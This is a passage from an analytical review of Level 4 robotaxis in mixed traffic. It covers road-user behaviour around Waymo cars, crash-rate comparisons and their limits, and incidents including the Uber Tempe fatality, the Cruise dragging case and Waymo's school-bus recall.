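In Britain it is an offence to obstruct free passage along a highway, to damage a vehicle without lawful excuse, or to tamper with its brakes or "other mechanism". The law commissions thought that "mechanism" probably included sensors and asked whether the law should say so explicitly.

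Reports of obstruction also need to be compared with the distance driven. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. A hundred incidents over that distance would be about one every 2.7 million miles. They would be serious for the passengers involved, but at that rate they would not bring a city's traffic to a halt.

### What people do around automated cars

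Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used the largest set of road data in this section. For *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, they searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle.

| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
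| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the driver cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers left about 2 m less space in front of a Waymo. The difference is small by the usual measure (0.22 standard deviations), but it remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

They suggest that some drivers exploit the Waymo's caution, and note that drivers who cut in were usually going faster than the Waymo. But a faster car in front is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases. Drivers also left the shortest gaps less often in front of a Waymo, which is hard to explain if they were taking advantage of it. The data fit the idea that drivers are relaxed around a Waymo at least as well as the idea that they exploit it. Because the study compares two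 kinds of vehicle without following either over time, it cannot show whether drivers have grown bolder.

Experiments suggest that how people act around automated cars depends on what they have heard about them. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found that drivers overtook in the same way whether the oncoming car was automated or human-driven. It cites two experiments in which drivers at junctions accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars. In both, the researchers had told participants how those cars behaved. In three others, the researchers told participants nothing and found no significant difference. This fits the theory, in which *p* is what a person believes about the car, and suggests that a robotaxi's reputation could change how people act around it. Participants who heard that a car was cautious may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and acted accordingly.

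Results for pedestrians are mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a virtual-reality experiment in Leeds in which the 20 participants were less likely to cross if they thought the vehicle was automated, and a Chinese online survey of 589 people in which those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. In Toronto, Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (*Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, 2026) found no significant difference between sessions with only automated cars and sessions with only human-driven ones. They think the effect depends on context.

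*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) identified 23 cases on real streets in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle instead of pushing in. Nine involved automated vehicles, although the data included relatively few of them. In the German study with a hidden driver, however, people started to cross sooner than they did for an ordinary car.

The prediction is that people will learn to take advantage of these vehicles, so studies of repeated encounters matter most, but there is little evidence from them. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), people's everyday crossing habits did not predict how they crossed in front of virtual automated cars. The paper infers that their experience during the experiment mattered more, but the lack of a correlation is weak evidence for that. Some of the cyclists in *Understanding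 cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* became more confident as they got used to the vehicle, but it was a slow car on a closed course, and their confidence does not show that they took advantage of it.

*Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes several participants who moved towards the edge of the road to see whether the car would stop. People might begin to learn that a car will yield by testing it this way. Soni and Fox had data on 20 crossings per person, which could have shown such learning, but they pooled the crossings, so their results do not show whether anyone was bolder on the twentieth than on the first.

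The Scottish Law Commission also reports many examples of pedestrians stepping in front of automated vehicles during trials on public roads. Its summary gives no rate and no comparison with ordinary cars, so this evidence is anecdotal.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025, people in San Francisco began to notice Waymo's cars driving more assertively. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives several examples. One man had just walked past the front of a waiting Waymo when it began to accelerate. A regular passenger said that the cars now went round obstacles that used to hold them up. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before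 a pedestrian had finished crossing.

These are anecdotes, and people notice a rude robotaxi more than a polite one, but Waymo has confirmed the change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a parked delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) also treats Ludwick's statement as confirmation.

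Ludwick did not say that people had taken advantage of Waymo's cars until the company changed how they drive, so this does not prove Millard-Ball and Fox right. A car that waits behind a double-parked truck for several minutes is being too cautious, and the truck's driver is not playing a game of chicken with it.

The change also suggests a way out of Fox's dilemma. In the crosswalk story, the car moved off only once the man was clear of it. A car can take its turn promptly and still stop for everyone in its way, without threatening to hit anybody. This would not get it through a solid stream of people, but it would save much of the time an over-cautious car wastes. It would be harder on slow walkers, because a car that pulls away just behind someone is frightening, and more so if it starts to creep before they are out of the way.

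### Measuring it over time

A good test would start when robotaxis arrive in a district and repeat the same count a year later. Researchers would choose crossing places without traffic lights and look at every case in which a pedestrian is at the kerb and a car is, say, three to five seconds away. They would record how often people step out in front of robotaxis (*R*) and human-driven cars (*H*). The effect of experience with robotaxis is then

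(*R*₂ − *R*₁) − (*H*₂ − *H*₁)

where 1 is the first count and 2 the second. If the share who step out rises from 10% to 16% for robotaxis and from 10% to 11% for other cars, the effect is 5 percentage points. Subtracting the change for other cars removes the influence of weather, new road markings and anything else that affects both.

Researchers would need about 7,400 encounters for each kind of car in each count, or about 30,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points from a starting rate of 10%. Robotaxis already record the people and cars around them, so a large fleet could record that many encounters in weeks. The companies would have to share the recordings or let someone independent count the encounters.

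They would also have to say when they changed the software, because more assertive cars could make people wait again and so hide the effect. Better still, a company could introduce the assertive version in randomly chosen districts first. Choosing individual cars at random would not work, because pedestrians can't tell which version is coming and respond to what they expect of robotaxis in general.

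Researchers should count deliberate obstruction separately, such as when someone stays in front of a car for more than ten seconds with a clear way past. Otherwise, a few pranksters who return every night could make it seem that people across the city are losing their fear of cars.

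## How Level 4 vehicles have behaved in mixed traffic

Level 4 vehicles have now driven far enough in ordinary traffic for researchers to compare what they do with what people expect from that level. Crash rates show how often robotaxis hurt someone, but they leave out incidents such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or blocking a junction for half an hour. Investigators' files cover such incidents but can't show how common they are.

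In these files, the ADS sometimes misjudges what is around it, sometimes detects everything that matters but still breaks a traffic rule, and sometimes makes things worse with its fallback. Pedestrians can guard against some of these failures better than others.

### Fleets and miles

By the summer of 2026, anyone with Waymo's app could hail a driverless car in more than ten American cities. Waymo was also preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

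Waymo owns roughly 3,900 vehicles, an estimate based on St-Pierre's French-language report *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), in which 2,895 vehicles make up nearly three-quarters of the fleet. An October headline linked in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions a plan to quintuple the fleet to 20,000, which implies a similar current size of about 4,000.

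Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so more than 90 million of these miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

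Other companies run driverless cars, including Zoox in the United States and Baidu and Pony.ai in China. American operators must report crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's largest peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with injuries to cyclists. The company has since applied the same method to almost five times as many miles, with similar results. The table counts crashes that injured anyone, regardless of who was at fault.

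| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −85% to −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63% to −92% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% | −94% to −98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | −36% to −58% |

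The last column gives a rough 95% interval, which accounts for chance in Waymo's small counts but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers. The differences for pedestrians and cyclists are large even at the cautious end of each interval. Seven pedestrian crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 39 million miles.

The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Usually another vehicle runs into the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from all American operators between 2021 and 2024. Another vehicle ran into the ADS vehicle about eight times as often as the ADS vehicle ran into another. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one striking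 vehicle and one struck vehicle.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has compared rear-end crash rates for Waymos and human-driven cars. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The first finding suggests that robotaxis do not brake too abruptly for the drivers behind them.

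Teoh and two colleagues used a different method from Waymo's. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often report nothing. To account for this difference, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded those that happened off public roads, without the automation engaged, or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

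Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts it 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little. Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and that human drivers at the average rate would have had about two reportable crashes over that distance.

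IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as the 82% that Waymo calculates for its longer period. The agreement is reassuring because Waymo had no part in deciding which crashes IIHS counted. However, the check is only partly independent because IIHS took its mileage from Waymo and its accounts of each crash from the companies.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Waymo produced both the cars and the benchmark, though it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo divides the human figures by 0.68 to compensate. If it corrects every type of crash equally, removing the correction would shrink the difference from 93% to 89% for pedestrians and from 86% to 80% for cyclists. The correction matters much more for front-to-rear crashes, where the difference would shrink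 from 48% to 23%.

The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries today, but Britain's legal standard is a careful and competent driver. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Careful and competent drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's on injury crashes. This seems unlikely for all crashes together, but they could plausibly match Waymo on rear-end crashes, where they would need only half the average rate.

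*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports on a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Newer cars crash less, and Waymo's are fairly new, but the study suggests that this explains little of the difference, because Waymo also had 90% fewer of these claims than drivers of recent models.

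Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passenger, and that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often human and ADS crashes cause an injury. This is a serious problem when judging how well Waymo protects passengers, but it matters much less for pedestrians, who are just as exposed to an empty car as to a full one.

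Other gaps in the comparison are harder to correct. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison excludes motorways, and its cities get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also says its cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

The comparison has a more basic limitation for other road users because it counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and a lorry hits the cyclist, the comparison leaves out the crash.

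The companies also write the crash accounts. Jang used a language model to classify these accounts and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed the ADS vehicle as the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7, so Jang relied on the contact points for the rear-end result. People who read only the companies' accounts will tend to blame the other driver.

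### What is known about other operators

IIHS counted 159 crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, including crashes of vehicles with a human supervisor on board. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies 10. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether 10 crashes is a good or bad record for Zoox.

Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and the share in which a vehicle crashes without hitting another road user is also smaller. But Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, and Cruise for most of the rest. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, so the analysis is of very little use for judging the companies that now compete with Waymo.

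### Detecting people and driving with caution

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the system as Level 4, and a safety operator sat at the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these several times. At each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

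At about 44 mph (70 km/h), the car covered some 110 m in those 5.6 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in under 30 m. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed any response for one second under a further rule that Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

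SAE's rules give a prototype the level of the intended product, so Uber's test car was correctly classified as Level 4 because Uber hoped to build a Level 4 car. The prototype's safety still depended on a person, who wasn't watching the road when the car hit the woman in Tempe.

In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the crash within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

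NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. It is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for those surroundings, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact.

Waymo said at the time that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the ADS reacted very well. But the comparison covers only reactions, and a careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly.

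A small difference in speed could have mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its speed at impact is

*v*ᵢ = √(*v*₀² − 2*ad*)

where *v*₀ is the speed before braking. Going from 17 mph to 6 mph means that 2*ad* was 17² − 6² = 253 in these units. With the same braking over the same distance, any car that started below about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This supports NHTSA's decision to look at caution as well as reaction time, although it does not show that 17 mph was negligent. Sensors can't see through a parked SUV, and people near a school can't count on fast braking to make up for that.

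### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph.

The following month, in a recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise told regulators that the ADS had misclassified the crash as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a side collision. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that every Level 4 feature must be able to reach unaided. The fallback ran as designed, but only after the ADS had misperceived the crash. A person who had just hit a pedestrian would have looked for her before moving the car. This is perhaps the clearest case of something people ordinarily expect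 of drivers that the definition of Level 4 does not include.

Cruise responded by making its cars stay put after this kind of collision. California's DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues say the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were enough to shut down both companies' Level 4 programmes, but warn that such well-known cases may not be typical.

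Level 4 vehicles can also cause problems by staying stopped. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo says its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm what it had detected, and with so many lights out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

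These queues build up suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are standing at dark junctions. Together they block the city, even though each may be acting sensibly by itself. The last of them will wait seven and a half minutes.

People can expect a robotaxi to stop when its driving system is uncertain, but not to get out of the way. Other drivers already run into stopped robotaxis. Jang found that in same-direction sideswipes, the ADS vehicle was standing still 65% of the time, against 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Many of these collisions are probably minor scrapes by people squeezing past, and they are easy to avoid because a stopped car is visible and isn't moving unpredictably.

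### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may cross the road in front of it. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in Austin and Atlanta.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's fleet receives a software release dated 20 August |
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
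| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after reports of a car driving round a school bus in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a correction on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a school bus after wrong advice from a remote assistant |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

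Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS has features that keep it from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted others' actions. As a result, a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

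Waymo's cars had detected the stopped school bus and had usually begun to obey the rule to stop for it, but a courtesy rule then overrode this safety rule. The correction gave the safety rule priority. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. It argued that the sensors could still detect a child while the car was passing a bus. This lowers the risk, but the law makes traffic stop so that a child's safety does not depend on each driver's reactions.

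Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said the corrections it had already made were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

Five weeks later, at about 7:55 on a January morning, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs the encounter from video.

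1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three human-driven cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

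Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the Waymo behaved no worse than the traffic around it, and for a while it behaved better. That comparison is a poor defence because Waymo argues that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. The driver behind may also have taken the Waymo's departure as a sign that it was all right to go.

The ADS was right to stop, but the human assistant's wrong answer led it to proceed. The November correction could not have prevented that, because it changed how the software ranks its own rules. A safer design would require a second opinion before accepting a "No" that contradicts flashing red lights, or at least a second look once the other traffic has gone. A wrong "No" may send the car toward a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer than it needs to.

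It makes no difference to the family at the kerb whether the car's software or a remote assistant in Michigan made the mistake. Under SAE's definitions, the ADS was driving throughout, and Level 4 does not guarantee that a remote assistant's advice will be good.

#### Did the correction work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

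Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Both statements are weaker than they sound. In NHTSA's case, the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine school weeks before the correction. If the agency's count ran to November 2026, it would cover about 35 school weeks afterwards, and an unchanged weekly number would put 80% of the incidents after the correction. A bare majority after the correction would therefore mean that the weekly number fell by about three-quarters. If the count stopped at the end of March, after about 16 school weeks, a bare majority would mean a fall of about 45%. The majority shows that the incidents continued, but not whether the correction did a lot of good or none, and the number that would settle this is confidential.

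The eight months without a citation that Waymo mentions in its reply are good news, but they don't prove that its cars passed no school buses in that time. A citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car and somebody to issue the ticket. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

The local counts are also inconclusive. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the 19 to the 2025 school year. NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. Some of the difference may be because not every violation led to a ticket.

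Some human drivers always stop for school buses and others are careless, but a faulty software release gives thousands of robotaxis the same fault within weeks. An update can also remove the fault from all of them within weeks, as happened in November 2025 if the correction worked. No campaign aimed at human drivers could do the same. Other road users cannot rely entirely on their past experience of robotaxis, because a car that waited properly for a school bus in spring may have different software in autumn.

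### Police officers and fire crews

Emergency scenes are hard for an ADS because the ordinary rules do not apply. An officer may wave traffic through a red light, and a firefighter may need a car to mount the kerb. In 2019, Waymo published a video of one of its cars following a police officer's hand signals at a junction where the traffic lights had failed. This one success shows that a Level 4 vehicle can respond to such gestures, but not how often it does.

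By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which Cruise or Waymo cars had got in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. That month, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was answering a call. California's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

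In late 2025, bystanders in Los Angeles filmed a Waymo driving its passengers past a man on the ground while police were arresting him. Most human drivers would have seen the police cars and turned round, even without a signal from an officer.

These cases involve several kinds of failure. A car that drives past an arrest may have detected every person there without recognising what was happening. When a car stops in front of a fire engine, it may have recognised the engine but had no better plan than to stand still. Engineers cannot solve this simply by programming the ADS to keep clear of priority vehicles, because in the school-bus defect that instruction caused Waymos to drive past the stop arms.

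Federal crash reports don't record when a car ignores a gesture or when a fire crew has to drive around it. To learn how often this happens, cities would have to count such encounters themselves, including the successful ones. Fifty obstructions in a year would be 10% of encounters if fire crews met robotaxis 500 times, but only 0.1% if they met them 50,000 times.

Until someone does that, an officer has good reason to treat a robotaxi's response to a wave as uncertain. If the car stays stopped, the officer can speak to a person over the voice link that California now requires. If it keeps moving, there may be no time for that, and the safest course is to get people out of its path, as the officer would with a human driver who had not noticed the signal.
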